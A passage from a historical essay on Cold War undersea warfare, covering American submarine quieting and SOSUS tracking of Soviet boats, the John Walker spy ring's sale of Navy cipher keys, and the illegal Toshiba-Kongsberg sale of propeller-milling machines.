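Acoustic data also corrected American estimates of Soviet engineering. Intelligence analysts had assumed that Soviet designers could not fit more horsepower into a given space than American designers did. They therefore estimated the top speed of the November class at 22 knots, and later that of both the Alfa, an attack submarine, and the Papa, a cruise-missile submarine, at 28. Rule (2014), in *The Value of Engineering Inputs to Analyses of Acoustic Data*, gives the true speeds as 28, 41 and 45 knots respectively, and says it took acoustic data to show that the assumption was badly wrong. By the 1980s, Navy listeners could often identify a Soviet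 vessel down to its name and hull number, according to *The War Beneath the Seas* (Beck, Willenson and Horrock, 1985).

### Fifty days behind a Yankee

The most demanding use of the lead was trailing, or following a Soviet submarine for days or weeks without its crew noticing. The follower usually stayed behind the target, where the target's sonar was blocked by its own hull and propeller noise. Earlier boats could do this, but Cote credits the Sturgeon class, which entered service from 1967, with making it routine. Its large spherical bow sonar covered a much wider angle than the Skipjacks' sonar, so the crew was less likely to lose a target that turned.

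In 2000 the Navy released two heavily censored reports of such trails. The longer one describes how USS Batfish, a Sturgeon, trailed a Yankee, one of the ballistic missile submarines that the Soviet Union had been sending towards the American coasts since the late 1960s. Batfish's captain, Thomas Evans, recalled in an interview reproduced in the U.S. Naval Institute's *ten years ago this would have gotten someone into trouble* (2009) that the submarine left Charleston, South Carolina, on 2 March 1978 and set up a patrol zone about 200 miles north of the Arctic Circle. Batfish was waiting for a Yankee to sail. According to Polmar and Moore, in *Cold War Strategic ASW* (ASW is anti-submarine warfare), Norwegian intelligence and American satellites had warned that one probably would, and the SOSUS array off Norway detected it as it rounded the North Cape.

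Batfish made contact on 17 March, towing an array 1,100 feet long. It followed the Yankee for 51 hours and 350 nautical miles, then lost it in a severe storm. The Navy sent a P-3 Orion patrol aircraft from Iceland, which helped find the Yankee again, and on 21 March Batfish regained firm contact between Iceland and the Faroes. It then kept continuous contact for 44 days. The Yankee spent 19 of those days on alert, much of the time some 1,600 nautical miles from the American coast, which was about the range of its missiles. During the operation Batfish travelled 10,369 miles and the Yankee 8,871. Smithsonian Magazine's *Run Silent, Run Deep* reports no sign that the Soviet crew knew they were being followed.

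Evans told the magazine that his task was to stay close enough to hear the Yankee's machinery and propeller but far enough away that the Yankee couldn't hear him. He could do this only if Batfish could hear the Yankee from farther away than the Yankee could hear Batfish. If those distances were ten miles and one mile, for example, Evans would have had nine miles to work in.

The Yankee's crew made their submarine easier to trail. They used their active sonar every one to three hours for most of the patrol, came to periscope depth twice a day, and turned to listen behind them on a rigid schedule. Evans was sure that a Soviet captain would drop these habits in a war. Holding the trail mattered because, according to Polmar and Moore, the American plan was to sink a missile submarine as it fired its first missiles. Some proposals called for sinking it as soon as the trailing crew heard its missile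 hatches opening.

The other report covers USS Guardfish, a boat of Thresher's class. In May 1972, after the United States had mined North Vietnamese ports, the Soviet Union sent five nuclear submarines armed with missiles to the South China Sea. Guardfish followed one of them, the Echo-class K-184, for 28 days and 6,100 nautical miles, according to Everand's *Capt David C Minton III USN*, a bookseller's page for a memoir that the two captains later wrote together. South of Okinawa, heavy rain and other natural noise made the sonar almost useless, and Minton had to go closer to keep contact, which raised the risk that the Soviet crew would hear him. The crew may have had a hint of Guardfish anyway, because in K-184's account, reproduced in Red Banner Northern Fleet (2008), they picked up three seconds of radar from an empty horizon while at periscope depth and thought it might come from an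 American submarine of Guardfish's class.

We can't tell how often trailing worked from two trails that the Navy chose to make public. Polmar and Moore write that Soviet missile submarines sometimes reached the Atlantic or Pacific unnoticed, and that American boats sometimes lost them. Trailing was also dangerous. Unofficial estimates put the number of collisions involving American and Soviet nuclear submarines at 20 to 40, and many of them probably happened during trails.

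### Designers against listeners

The lead in quietness would have shrunk if American boats had stayed as they were in 1961. It lasted largely because of a contest inside the Navy. Designers at the David Taylor Model Basin, the Navy's ship research centre near Washington, tried to build submarines that SOSUS couldn't detect, while Bell Laboratories and several oceanographic institutes tried to improve SOSUS so that it could. During Thresher's early trials, the contest revealed tonals at the blade rate. The Navy also used the network to check boats already in service, since a new spike in a submarine's signature often meant that one piece of machinery had begun to wear.

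The Navy's listening systems improved too. Engineers divided some of the 40-hydrophone cables into two arrays of 20 that covered different directions. This reduced array gain by about 3 dB but let one cable cover two good sound paths. Better computers split the sound into ever narrower frequency bands. The engineers knew from the start that quiet Soviet submarines could make passive listening useless, so in the early and mid-1960s the Navy also tried Project Artemis, a giant active sonar meant to search whole oceans. The engineers struggled to build a powerful enough transmitter, and echoes from the sea floor and everything else in the water cluttered the returns.

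American designers continued to give up speed for quietness, and the Sturgeons were quieter but slower than Thresher's class. The Navy built 37 Sturgeons by 1975, along with experimental boats that each tested one idea. One of these, USS Narwhal, had a reactor whose cooling water could circulate by natural convection, which reduced the need for the pumps that had made Nautilus so loud. Narwhal was the quietest attack submarine in the American fleet in the 1970s, according to TWZ's *How The Experimental USS Narwhal Ended Up Being The Navy's Stealthiest Nuclear Submarine*.

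Every year the submarine force also held an exercise called Big Daddy, in which its boats hunted one another. Analysts used the results to model how a real hunt would go. Paul Nitze, the Secretary of the Navy, told Congress in 1965 that American submarines had perhaps been tougher opponents in training than a real enemy would be.

### "No real magic"

A month earlier Robert Morse, the Navy's assistant secretary for research and development, had told a House committee that the acoustic advantage came from engineers' attention to the whole submarine, not from an invention. They had looked at every piece of machinery and how it was mounted, and at every connection to the sea, such as cooling pumps that could send noise out along with the water. He doubted that they would have got so far without good measurements of American submarines, or without knowing from the Navy's anti-submarine work how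 much noise mattered.

A congressman asked whether the Soviets could do the same. Morse said yes, because there were "no secrets or no real magic in the technology that we have used". The hard part was turning the technology into engineering practice, which took many small steps.

His answer helps to show what a spy could and couldn't have stolen. The principles of quieting were hardly secret if an official could outline them to Congress, but the navy did keep secret how loud each American boat was at each frequency, how far away SOSUS could hear a Soviet one, and where the arrays lay. A competitor who obtained those figures would learn how far behind he was and which noises gave him away, but not how to fix them. That knowledge was spread across design offices, shipyards and suppliers, much of it as habits of inspection and accumulated corrections. Fixes could also take years, because a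 fault that engineers could find only at sea might have to be corrected in a new boat. According to the dates in the U.S. Navy's *Gurnard II*, one Sturgeon, USS Gurnard, was expected to take nearly four years from the laying of its keel to its completion in the autumn of 1968.

Cote draws a gloomier conclusion from the same testimony. He argues that the Soviets would have caught up quickly if the Americans had relaxed, since the lead rested on attention to detail and no fundamental breakthrough. That speed is doubtful, because Thresher went to sea in 1961 and, on Cote's own reading of the evidence, the Soviet Navy probably didn't adopt rafting until the Victor III of the late 1970s. A lead built on small steps can still last a long time if the other side doesn't start on them or can't carry them out.

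### Why Soviet submarines stayed loud

In the early 1960s, American planners based their requirements on a future Soviet fleet with submarines as good as American ones, in the numbers that Soviet yards could build. From 1968, the Soviets introduced a second generation of three classes: the Yankee, the Victor attack submarine, and the Charlie, which could fire missiles at ships without surfacing. They eventually built 34 Yankees, 18 Charlies and 23 of the first two versions of the Victor. These boats were quieter than the first generation, but SOSUS and American submarines could still hear them well. Cote writes that, by some measures, the American advantage had grown by the early 1970s.

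The Delta was an enlarged Yankee whose missiles had a much longer range, so it could stay close to home. The Navy's technical specialists then predicted that the Deltas going to sea in 1976 would show a fundamental quieting programme. The boats did not, and one of the specialists later admitted that "we lost a lot of credibility". The mistake was understandable, because the specialists knew that quieting was possible and very valuable, and assumed that their Soviet counterparts could see this too.

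Cote argues that Soviet designers lacked the awareness of anti-submarine warfare that drove American quieting. The behaviour of the Yankee that Batfish trailed fits this well, since its captain would hardly have sent out sonar pulses every few hours if he had believed that someone might be listening. But the Soviet Navy wasn't wholly ignorant. Its submarines sometimes hid their noise by sailing near large merchant ships, or shut down noisy machinery where they expected SOSUS to hear them. By the mid-1970s it had also moved some of its best attack submarines from the Mediterranean to the western Atlantic, perhaps to protect the Yankees there. It probably still lacked detail about what the Americans could hear. Engineers could do little with the knowledge that a submarine was audible. They needed to know, for example, that the Americans could hear one particular pump at 500 miles.

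Another explanation, that Soviet admirals cared more about speed or depth than quiet, is weak. They did want speed, and the Alfa got it from a compact reactor cooled by liquid metal. An American expert quoted by Beck and colleagues says that the first time an Alfa ran at full speed in the Barents Sea, a SOSUS station at Bermuda picked up the noise. But the Soviet Union built only six production Alfas and a single Papa, so extreme speed can't explain why the far more numerous Yankees were loud. Depth explains even less. Western analysts credited the Alfa with 2,000 feet or more, but its titanium hull served mainly to save weight, and Cote puts its real operating depth at about 1,100 feet, which is less than Thresher's.

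The number of submarines the Soviet Union was building is a more likely explanation for their noise. Between 1958 and 1968 the Soviet Navy put 55 first-generation nuclear submarines to sea, all with basically the same machinery. A shipyard under pressure to deliver that many boats has little reason to stop and rework the mountings of every pump, though no Soviet planning document is on hand to confirm that this happened.

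Design also mattered, but it can't explain all the noise. All the first-generation boats had a double hull, which disturbed the water at speed, and two fast-turning propellers, which cavitated loudly. The Charlies had a single propeller and a top speed of only 24 knots, but they were still easy to hear. Neither hull shape nor the number of propellers accounts for the tonals from pumps, generators and gears, which SOSUS could follow for thousands of miles.

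The main Russian testimony comes from a specialist in submarine noise, whom Rule quotes in *A Russian Discussion of Submarine Gear Noise (Dated But Still Useful)* (2014). Heattributes the delay mainly to the Soviet lag in manufacturing, above all in cutting gears. When gear teeth don't fit exactly, the load passes from one tooth to the next in a series of small knocks, and the hull carries the sound into the sea. The specialist reports that improving the accuracy of the teeth on the main gears from 0.1 to 0.01 millimetres made a submarine 30 to 40 dB quieter. That figure is plausible for the gear tones alone, but hard to believe for a whole submarine, since the pumps and the propeller would still have made noise.

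Some writers suspect, on indirect evidence, that the Soviet Navy also had little leverage over its shipyards. The Charlie, a submarine meant for attacking aircraft carriers, apparently had one reactor instead of the usual two because reactor factories couldn't keep up with demand. This left it too slow to stay with carriers in the open ocean. A navy that accepted this probably couldn't reject a submarine over a fault such as a noisy pump.

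Poor gears can't explain the late start, however. Rafting compensates for noisy machinery, so a navy with badly cut gears had more reason to adopt it, yet the Soviet Navy seems to have waited about 17 years after Thresher. The engineering was hard, but Soviet designers were capable enough to build a titanium submarine with a liquid-metal reactor. Most likely, weak information and other priorities delayed the start, and the factories then limited how quiet the submarines could become. If so, stolen secrets could have brought the start forward, while better machine tools would have helped only once the effort was under way.

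### Hiding the network from its users

To keep its information advantage, the Navy had to limit how it used the information. Even the name SOSUS was secret until about 1967. The Navy treated the network as an intelligence source, and the people who guarded it were reluctant to share its data with the aircraft and submarine crews who would need it in a war. Those crews had to practise in peacetime, but if an aircraft had flown straight to a Soviet submarine in mid-ocean, the submarine's crew would have had a fair idea of what had found them.

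The Navy compromised by disguising where its information came from, much as the Allies had done with decoded German messages in the Second World War. Crews following up a SOSUS contact on a Soviet submarine could use only passive methods, because the pulse from an active buoy would have alerted the submarine's crew that they had been found. Many exercises used friendly or neutral vessels as targets. In one common exercise, aircraft went after diesel trawlers, whose signatures resemble those of snorkelling submarines.

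This made training less realistic. A trawler doesn't dive, turn to listen behind it or try to get away, and a crew that isn't allowed to use active sonar against a real Soviet submarine gets little practice in the last stage of an attack. Secrecy also affected planning. Until the late 1970s even the Navy's top-secret documents didn't mention the trailing of missile submarines, according to Polmar and Moore, so officers who relied on those documents planned for war without accounting for one of the Navy's most important capabilities.

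The precautions were designed against an observer who could see only where American ships and aircraft went, and they gave much less protection against someone who could read the Navy's messages. Beck and colleagues point out that if the Soviets learned even that an American ship had followed a certain Soviet submarine on a certain day, they would learn what the Navy had known, and when.

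## 1967 to 1985: the Walker spy ring and what it told Moscow

At the end of 1967 John Walker, a US Navy chief warrant officer who specialised in communications, began selling the Soviet Union the settings of American cipher machines, which allowed it to read some of the Navy's messages. He continued for more than 17 years, at first alone and later with a friend, his brother and his son.

Walker's record was excellent, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010). He had joined as a radioman in 1955, served in a diesel submarine used to watch the Soviet port of Vladivostok, and passed the psychological screening for people who work around nuclear weapons. He then served in two ballistic missile submarines and ran the radio room of the second. By 1967 he was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia. He was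 also short of money. He had opened a bar near Charleston that brought in little, and he was driving a cab to make up the difference.

In October 1967 Walker photocopied a secret document at headquarters and put the copy in his pocket. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and asked for someone from security. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, distrusted people who offered themselves like this, and the FBI watched the embassy so closely that a walk-in looked like a trap. But Walker had brought the following month's key list for a cipher machine called the KL-47. The list came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for American codes. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, could compare it with NSA papers that another spy had already sold the KGB, and the markings and layout matched.

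Solomatin also liked that Walker wanted money and, unlike most impostors, didn't profess any love of communism. He talked with Walker alone for two hours, which no station chief was supposed to do with a stranger. Walker left hidden in an embassy car, with a few thousand dollars.

### A machine and a key

The key list was worth the risk because cipher machines use the key both to scramble messages and to recover them. A warship at sea gets its orders by radio, and anyone with a good receiver can pick up the signal, so the message needs to be scrambled. In a simple version, the message is a string of ones and zeros, and the machine uses the key to produce a second string of the same length. It compares the two digit by digit and transmits a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. If the message is 1011 and the key string is 0110, the machine transmits 1101. A second machine with the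 same key produces 0110 again, compares it with 1101 in the same way, and gets back 1011. An eavesdropper without the key has only 1101, which any four-digit message could have produced.

To read the Navy's traffic, the Soviets needed a recording of the signal, a machine of the right type (or enough knowledge to build one) and the key for that day. Their own listening stations could supply the recording. With the machine and the key, they could read the message as easily as the crew it was meant for, without breaking any code. Smith (1997), an American naval captain, compares the ring with the wartime reading of German ciphers in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, and thinks the machines were probably secure against codebreakers.

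Walker's most valuable target was the fleet broadcast, which carried all the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. Ships received it on the KWR-37, a machine that took a new key card every day. A Navy manual, *Radioman 3 & 2* (1978), advises operators to load the new card into a spare receiver about 45 minutes before the change and switch over in the last minute, to avoid losing urgent messages. According to WordDisk's encyclopedia article *KWR-37*, the Navy had to send a month's cards to every ship and to many shore stations. The Navy accounted for the cards strictly, but they were easy to copy.

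In a thesis on this system, Major Laura Heath concludes that its design made it effectively impossible to detect or stop a rogue insider (abstract in Schneier 2009, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*). Far too many people had access to the keys, background checks were cursory and often late, and several organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps. The audits could not have revealed illicit copying even in theory, because counting the cards in a safe shows whether one is missing, not whether someone has photographed it.

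Keys also took up very little film, since a few pictures of a key list could make every message the Navy sent with those keys readable. Walker used a Minox, which the CIA's museum page *Minox Camera* describes as a palm-sized camera that takes 50 pictures on a cassette. At one picture per message, a million messages would have filled 20,000 cassettes. Walker reckoned that photographing 20 of the hundreds of messages that crossed his desk in each watch would have used more than 100 rolls in six months. At first, each delivery had to fit inside a soft-drink can.

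### The Pueblo

In early January 1968 Walker gave the KGB a key list for another machine, the KW-7, which American forces used very widely. Crypto Museum gives an estimate of 38,000 built. Later that month North Korea seized the intelligence-gathering ship USS Pueblo, which had a KW-7 and its manuals on board.

Within two days of the Pueblo's capture, a North Korean aircraft left for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, according to a U.S. Naval Institute account based on the work of the historian Mitchell Lerner. The KGB sent experts to the port of Wonsan, where the ship was held. American intelligence also detected an enormous fax transmission to Moscow that may have been the manuals.

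The capture gave Moscow the cipher machine, and Walker was already selling the keys. The US Navy could have managed either loss alone, because it could issue new keys after losing a machine, and a month's stolen keys would not expose messages sent after they expired. The Navy did issue new keys after the capture, but Walker could sell those as well.

The Pueblo's contribution beyond what Walker could have provided alone is harder to judge. He also supplied information about the machines, and the KGB gave him a device for reading the wiring of the KL-47's rotors, the wheels that scramble its letters. Soviet engineers might eventually have built working copies without a captured machine, but the Pueblo probably saved them time, perhaps a lot. The Americans modified the KW-7 several times, including the part that generated the key string, so one captured KW-7 could not serve as a permanent model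 for copies.

The order of events is also uncertain. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter in an official American history of counterintelligence, dates Walker's embassy visit to late 1968, which would mean he sold nothing until after the Pueblo's capture. October 1967 is the better date, because Walker, Solomatin and Solomatin's deputy, Oleg Kalugin, all gave it. Either way, Moscow had both the machine and a supplier of keys by the end of 1968.

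### How the ring worked

The KGB kept its contact with Walker to a minimum. Kalugin spent weeks driving around Washington to find places where Walker could leave packages and pick up cash. The plan allowed for two exchanges a year. A KGB officer met Walker outside a department store in Virginia within a month of the embassy visit. Nobody from the KGB met him in person again for ten years.

As an armed forces courier, Walker could carry documents out of the Norfolk headquarters to his room, where he photographed them. Later posts were less convenient. In San Diego he had to take papers from a classified library past Marine guards. For one delivery in 1972, while serving on the supply ship Niagara Falls, he flew from Vietnam to the United States, visited his family as cover, and rejoined the ship in Hong Kong. He also forged papers to show that the Navy had renewed his security clearance. After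 a last posting in Norfolk, he retired in July 1976, became a private detective and managed other spies.

Walker's main source was now Jerry Whitworth, a fellow radioman. Walker had made his pitch to him in a San Diego restaurant in 1974. According to *Espionage Trial Focuses on Whitworth's Intent*, a newspaper report of Walker's testimony, he suggested that the buyer might be an ally such as Israel, organised crime, or the reference book *Jane's Fighting Ships*. Whitworth re-enlisted and served on the island of Diego Garcia, in the ship Niagara Falls (in Walker's old post), at a communications centre in Alameda, California, and in the aircraft carrier Enterprise. Two to four times a year he gave Walker 25 to 50 rolls of film. In Alameda, where it was harder to photograph documents unseen, he worked in a van parked near his office. Walker had bought the van, and the KGB paid him back.

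Whitworth's deliveries included data on the newest secure telephone and key lists for some or all of five cipher systems, two of which were the KW-7 and KWR-37. Prosecutors treated the key lists and key cards as the most sensitive material he had sold, according to *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*.

At a meeting in Casablanca in 1977, Walker's KGB contact denounced him for recruiting a second man, and Walker promised not to bring in anyone else. He broke the promise three times. In 1979 he tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who was in the Army, and she refused. Walker's older brother Arthur, a retired naval officer who owed him money, took documents from a defence contractor. In 1983, when Whitworth was losing his nerve, Walker recruited his son Michael, a young sailor who soon had a clerk's job in the carrier Nimitz. Michael copied more than 1,500 documents. When investigators searched his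 sleeping area, they found about 15 pounds of classified paper that he was supposed to have destroyed.

The pay figures in this table come from *Decade of the Spy*, except John Walker's, which is an estimate in FBI Studies (2015), a retrospective on the case.

| Member | Where he got material | Years active | Pay | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Walker | Navy headquarters in Norfolk, a supply ship | 1967–1985 | About $1 million | Life |
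| Jerry Whitworth | Ships and shore communications posts | 1975–1984 | At least $332,000 | 365 years, $410,000 fine |
| Arthur Walker | Defence contractor | 1981–1982 | $12,000 | Three life terms, $250,000 fine |
| Michael Walker | Aircraft carrier Nimitz | 1983–1985 | $1,000 | 25 years |

### Why nobody noticed

Some people noticed that Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests, and that the Soviets reacted with surprising calm to American operations near their coasts. Richard Haver, one of the Navy's most experienced analysts of the Soviet fleet, saw signs from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have. He sometimes wondered privately whether American communications were secure, but he had no proof that they weren't.

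Smith writes that when the Navy investigated such incidents, it usually blamed careless talk or movements that gave a plan away. Each explanation was reasonable on its own. The German navy had reasoned similarly in the Second World War. Its U-boat command suspected spies, radar and aircraft but never seriously suspected its own cipher. In both cases the investigators had a stake in the answer, because the German service that looked into the U-boat command's suspicions also ran the ciphers, and the NSA would have had to conclude that its own procedures had failed.

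Replacing the system would also have been expensive. Crypto Museum gives the KW-7's price as $4,500, so the 38,000 KW-7s had cost about $170 million, and the Navy used several other types of machine. Few officials would have proposed spending that much again on a suspicion. Even if the Navy had replaced the machines, the ring would have told Moscow about the new ones and sold it their keys.

Personnel screening was no better. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* that nearly 900,000 of the million people in the Department of the Navy held security clearances in 1985. Background-check offices were overloaded, and a retired Pentagon official said in the newspaper's *Sorting out Walker spy-case damage* that some of them worked to quotas and took shortcuts.

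### Barbara Walker's call

Within a year of Walker's visit to the embassy, his wife Barbara found a grocery bag full of classified documents, and he admitted what he was doing. He took her along to a drop, apparently to make her an accomplice. They later divorced. According to The Washington Post's *Spy Tip Followed Tarot Cards* (1985), she often threatened to report him and deliberated for about a year before she did.

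The FBI nearly missed the ring twice in 1984. In May, Whitworth began writing anonymously to its San Francisco office under the name "RUS", hinting at what he knew. *Spy Ring*, a magazine account of the case, reports that the bureau offered to pay his travel costs if he would meet an agent. He backed out, and the agents couldn't identify him. In November, Barbara Walker called the bureau. The agent who interviewed her on 29 November noted that she seemed to have been drinking when she opened the door and that she drank a large glass of vodka while they talked. He decided her story needed no follow-up, and the Boston office filed his report.

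About a month later a supervisor making a routine check of inactive files read it and sent it to Norfolk. Agents there opened an investigation in February 1985. Laura Walker confirmed that her father had tried to recruit her, and let the FBI record a telephone call in which he showed interest in her rejoining the military. The bureau tapped his telephones. On 20 May agents watched him leave a bag of classified documents from the Nimitz by a road in Maryland, and arrested him at a motel. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the number of documents at 127, and The Washington Post's *Spy Suspect Delivered to the FBI* (1985) puts it at 129. The KGB didn't believe that an angry former wife had exposed its best operation, and suspected that Western intelligence had compromised a KGB officer.

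John Walker pleaded guilty, agreed to tell investigators what he had sold, and testified against Whitworth. In return, the government gave his son Michael a shorter sentence. The prosecutor, Michael Schatzow, explained in UPI's *John Walker Tried for Espionage* that the government needed the information but would bargain only over the son's punishment, not the father's. Whitworth's lawyers argued that he had thought the material was going to a friendly country, but a jury convicted him. An appeals court upheld his conviction and 365-year sentence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*. Michael left prison in 2000. John and Arthur died in prison within two months of each other in 2014, and Whitworth was still serving his sentence when ClearanceJobs' *Codename Wind Flyer* (2022) appeared.

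### The estimate of the damage grows

The official view of the damage got worse as investigators learned more. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger first spoke of "a serious loss". A week later his spokesman said Weinberger now thought it "even more serious", as the Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Assessing Harm from Spying Case* (1985). In June, however, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, called the probable damage very serious but "not catastrophic", and said the Navy had the problem "bounded" and could leave it behind.

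That confidence ended in the summer, when Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer, defected and told the FBI that Walker's material had allowed the KGB to decipher more than a million messages. By the time the courts were sentencing the ring, Rear Admiral William Studeman, the director of naval intelligence, was speaking of "unprecedented damage and treachery". Weinberger concluded that the Soviet Union had made significant gains in naval warfare because of Walker. He said it had gained access to data on weapons and sensors, to naval tactics, and to the training and readiness of surface, submarine and air forces.

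In June 1985 Watkins had reason to play down the harm, because he had to reassure the fleet and the public. A year later the government had reason to stress it, because it was asking judges for very long sentences. Still, the later assessments deserve more weight, because they came after Yurchenko's defection and after Walker had begun to talk.

Nearly every account of the case now repeats the figure of a million messages. The FBI's *The Year of the Spy* says Walker compromised at least that many, but the figure comes from Yurchenko alone. According to Mathews (1986), in *Whitworth Receives 365 Years for Spying*, it reached the court that sentenced Whitworth in an affidavit by John Martin, the Justice Department's head of internal security. Yurchenko had not heard of the operation before Walker's arrest. The KGB briefed him afterwards because it wanted his advice on who might have betrayed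 it. The figure is therefore KGB officers' account of their own success, given to a colleague who later went back to the Soviet Union.

The figure of a million messages is still plausible, since it comes to about 160 a day over 17 years, and Walker alone saw hundreds in a watch. Smith thinks the Soviets could have read far more than a million. Nobody outside the Soviet archives knows how many messages analysts actually read, or which ones.

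### What the Navy was doing

The evidence is strongest for what Moscow learned about the US Navy's operations. Walker's plea and Whitworth's trial established that the two men had sold the cipher keys, and naval messages are mostly about ships' movements and orders. Studeman testified that the Soviets had probably read messages about the location and operations of ships, intelligence activities, and naval plans and procedures.

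It is less clear when the Soviets read the messages. With two exchanges a year, a used key list could be six months old before the KGB collected it. Soviet analysts would then have gone back to their recordings and read about operations that were long over. A list of future keys would have let them read messages on the day the Navy sent them. Walker later said that he had supplied mostly old lists, because the Navy guarded them less carefully, and that the KGB had advised him against taking future ones. Few commentators believe him, and the list he brought to the embassy was for the following month. Smith thinks that many messages were probably months old when the Soviets deciphered them, and that their tactical value was questionable in most cases. Old messages could also explain the well-placed spy ships, since an old message can contain the plan for an exercise that has not yet happened.

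Whether Walker's material helped North Vietnam is also disputed. Kalugin maintained that it did, and some observers have claimed that Moscow used it to warn Hanoi of American bombing raids. Solomatin, who helped decide what the KGB shared with its allies, said that Hanoi got very little, and only in general terms, to protect the source. His explanation fits how the KGB handled the rest of the Walker case.

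The public worried most about American missile submarines. George Carver, a former senior CIA official, said that the ring might have helped the Soviets to track them "with some precision". Stansfield Turner, a former director of the agency, thought the Soviets couldn't do so yet but might have picked up clues. The naval analyst Barry Blechman pointed out that one such clue would be how often a submarine has to come near the surface to receive messages. He nevertheless expected the submarines to remain safe until the end of the century, because knowing a quiet submarine's routine doesn't make it audible. Watkins said that whatever the ring had passed on about these submarines was out of date.

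### How well it tracked Soviet submarines

Moscow probably also learned how well the Americans could follow its submarines, though this has not been proven. When Walker began spying, he worked at a headquarters that dealt mainly with submarines, and Solomatin noticed at once that some of his papers concerned them. Anyone who read the submarine force's messages over several years would have found it hard not to notice that American boats were meeting Soviet ones far too often for chance. Watkins said the Navy had to assume that the Soviets knew details of the equipment and tactics it used to track submarines.

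That assumption was a precaution rather than a finding, however, and no American official has published a message about tracking that the Soviets are known to have read. Arthur Walker and his brother both testified that Arthur was recruited after he had taught anti-submarine warfare at an Atlantic Fleet school in the early 1970s. His spying in 1981 and 1982 produced two documents, a repair manual for command ships and a set of breakdown reports on landing craft.

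The evidence from Soviet behaviour at sea is mixed. Some Soviet crews took precautions against SOSUS, but the crew of the Yankee submarine that USS Batfish trailed in 1978, more than ten years after Walker's first sale, behaved as if nobody were listening. Either the Soviet Navy hadn't grasped how often the Americans trailed its submarines, or the few people who knew didn't tell the captains. The second explanation is quite possible, because the KGB shared Walker's material with very few people.

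### Did the ring drive Soviet submarines home?

During the 1970s, the Soviet Navy stopped relying on patrols near the American coast and began to keep its newest missile submarines in bastions, sea areas close to home where aircraft, ships and attack submarines could protect them. In 1985 the journalist Robert Toth linked this change to the Walker ring, and Cote cites Haver for the same view. On this account, the deciphered messages showed Soviet admirals that American submarines were trailing their missile boats, so the admirals pulled the boats back to waters where the Americans couldn't follow them so easily.

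The rival explanation is missile range. A Yankee had to come within about 1,600 nautical miles of its targets, so it had to cross the Atlantic and pass the American barriers. The Delta's first missile, which NATO called the SS-N-8, could fly about 4,200 nautical miles. Washington is roughly 3,600 nautical miles from the Barents Sea, so a Delta could hit the city from home waters.

The dates favour this explanation. Soviet designers had begun work on the Delta's missile in the mid-1960s, before Walker had sold anything, and the first Delta entered service at the end of 1972, only five years after he went to the embassy. Nor did the designers need a spy to see why a longer-range missile would be useful. Cote writes that both sides seem to have assumed that any Soviet missile submarine still behind the Western barriers when a war began would never get within range. A missile that could be fired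 from behind the barriers solved that problem, whether or not the Americans could trail a submarine in peacetime.

Yet a long-range missile allowed the retreat without requiring it. A Delta could also have hidden in the Atlantic, across a far larger area than a Yankee could, as American missile submarines did when they got longer-range missiles. The Soviet Navy chose instead to gather its boats in a few places that the Americans could easily guess, and to tie up many of its best attack submarines guarding them. That choice makes more sense if its admirals believed that the open ocean wasn't safe for their boats. Walker's material could have given them that belief or strengthened it. So could geography, since Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, or a general distrust of captains who were out of reach. The ring may well have influenced where the Deltas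 patrolled, but it is very unlikely to have made those patrols possible.

### How to build a quiet submarine

There is hardly any evidence that the ring told Moscow how to make a submarine quiet. Its members sold keys, messages, operational orders, war plans, intelligence digests and technical manuals, and the identified manuals were mainly for communications equipment. John Walker had served in nuclear submarines, but as a radioman. Michael's documents from the Nimitz included some on stealth methods, but an aircraft carrier's administration office is unlikely to have held drawings of a submarine's gears or machinery mountings.

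The messages could have shown the Soviet Navy how far behind it was. Smith considers this the most serious damage, because the ring taught the Soviet Navy about its own inferiority in technology and doctrine, and about where the next American weapons and sensors were heading. Solomatin took a similar view, telling the writer Pete Earley nearly ten years after the arrests that Walker had helped the KGB over time to understand how the American military actually thought. Even if this knowledge persuaded an admiral to demand quieter submarines, it couldn't help his shipyards build them.

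## 1980 to 1984: the illegal sale of propeller-milling machines

Between 1982 and 1984 a shipyard in Leningrad received eight large Japanese machines for cutting ship propellers, all of them more capable than Western export rules allowed. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, a legal study of the sale, Wrubel (1989) treats it as a result of the Walker spy ring, saying that Moscow learned from Walker that propeller noise gave its submarines away and then searched the West for better tools. Wrubel cites a magazine story and a newspaper story from 1987 as evidence. The link is possible, but Soviet yards had begun buying such machines from other Western firms years earlier.

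### Why a quiet propeller is hard to make

Designers can reduce a propeller's cavitation and its blade-rate tonals by changing the shape of the blades. Large blades spread the thrust over more area, so the pressure on them drops less and bubbles form only at higher speeds. Sweeping the blades back like scimitars, which engineers call skew, weakens the tonals. A straight blade enters the disturbed water behind a fin or rudder along its whole length at once, so the force on it changes suddenly, while a skewed blade enters gradually, from root to tip. The blades of a seven-bladed propeller are 51 degrees apart. If each sweeps back by about that much, the tip of one leaves the disturbed water just after the root of the next has entered it, and the force on the shaft hardly varies.

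Ira Dyer, a professor of ocean engineering whom Wrubel quotes, said that one watt of sound from a submarine's propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar was audible off Virginia. But one watt, spread evenly in all directions, gives a source level of about 171 dB, while Miasnikov's figure for a noisy submarine is 140 dB, or roughly a thousandth of a watt. Dyer's example therefore fits only a propeller that is cavitating hard.

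A good blade shape works only if the yard cuts it accurately. Water speeds up as it flows over a bump or ridge, so the pressure there is lower than on the rest of the blade. Bubbles form first where the pressure is lowest, so one badly finished patch can make the whole boat loud at a lower speed. The blades also have to match. If one of the seven pushes slightly harder than the others, the extra push comes around once per turn, which adds a tonal at the shaft speed (2 Hz at 120 turns a minute) and more at multiples of it.

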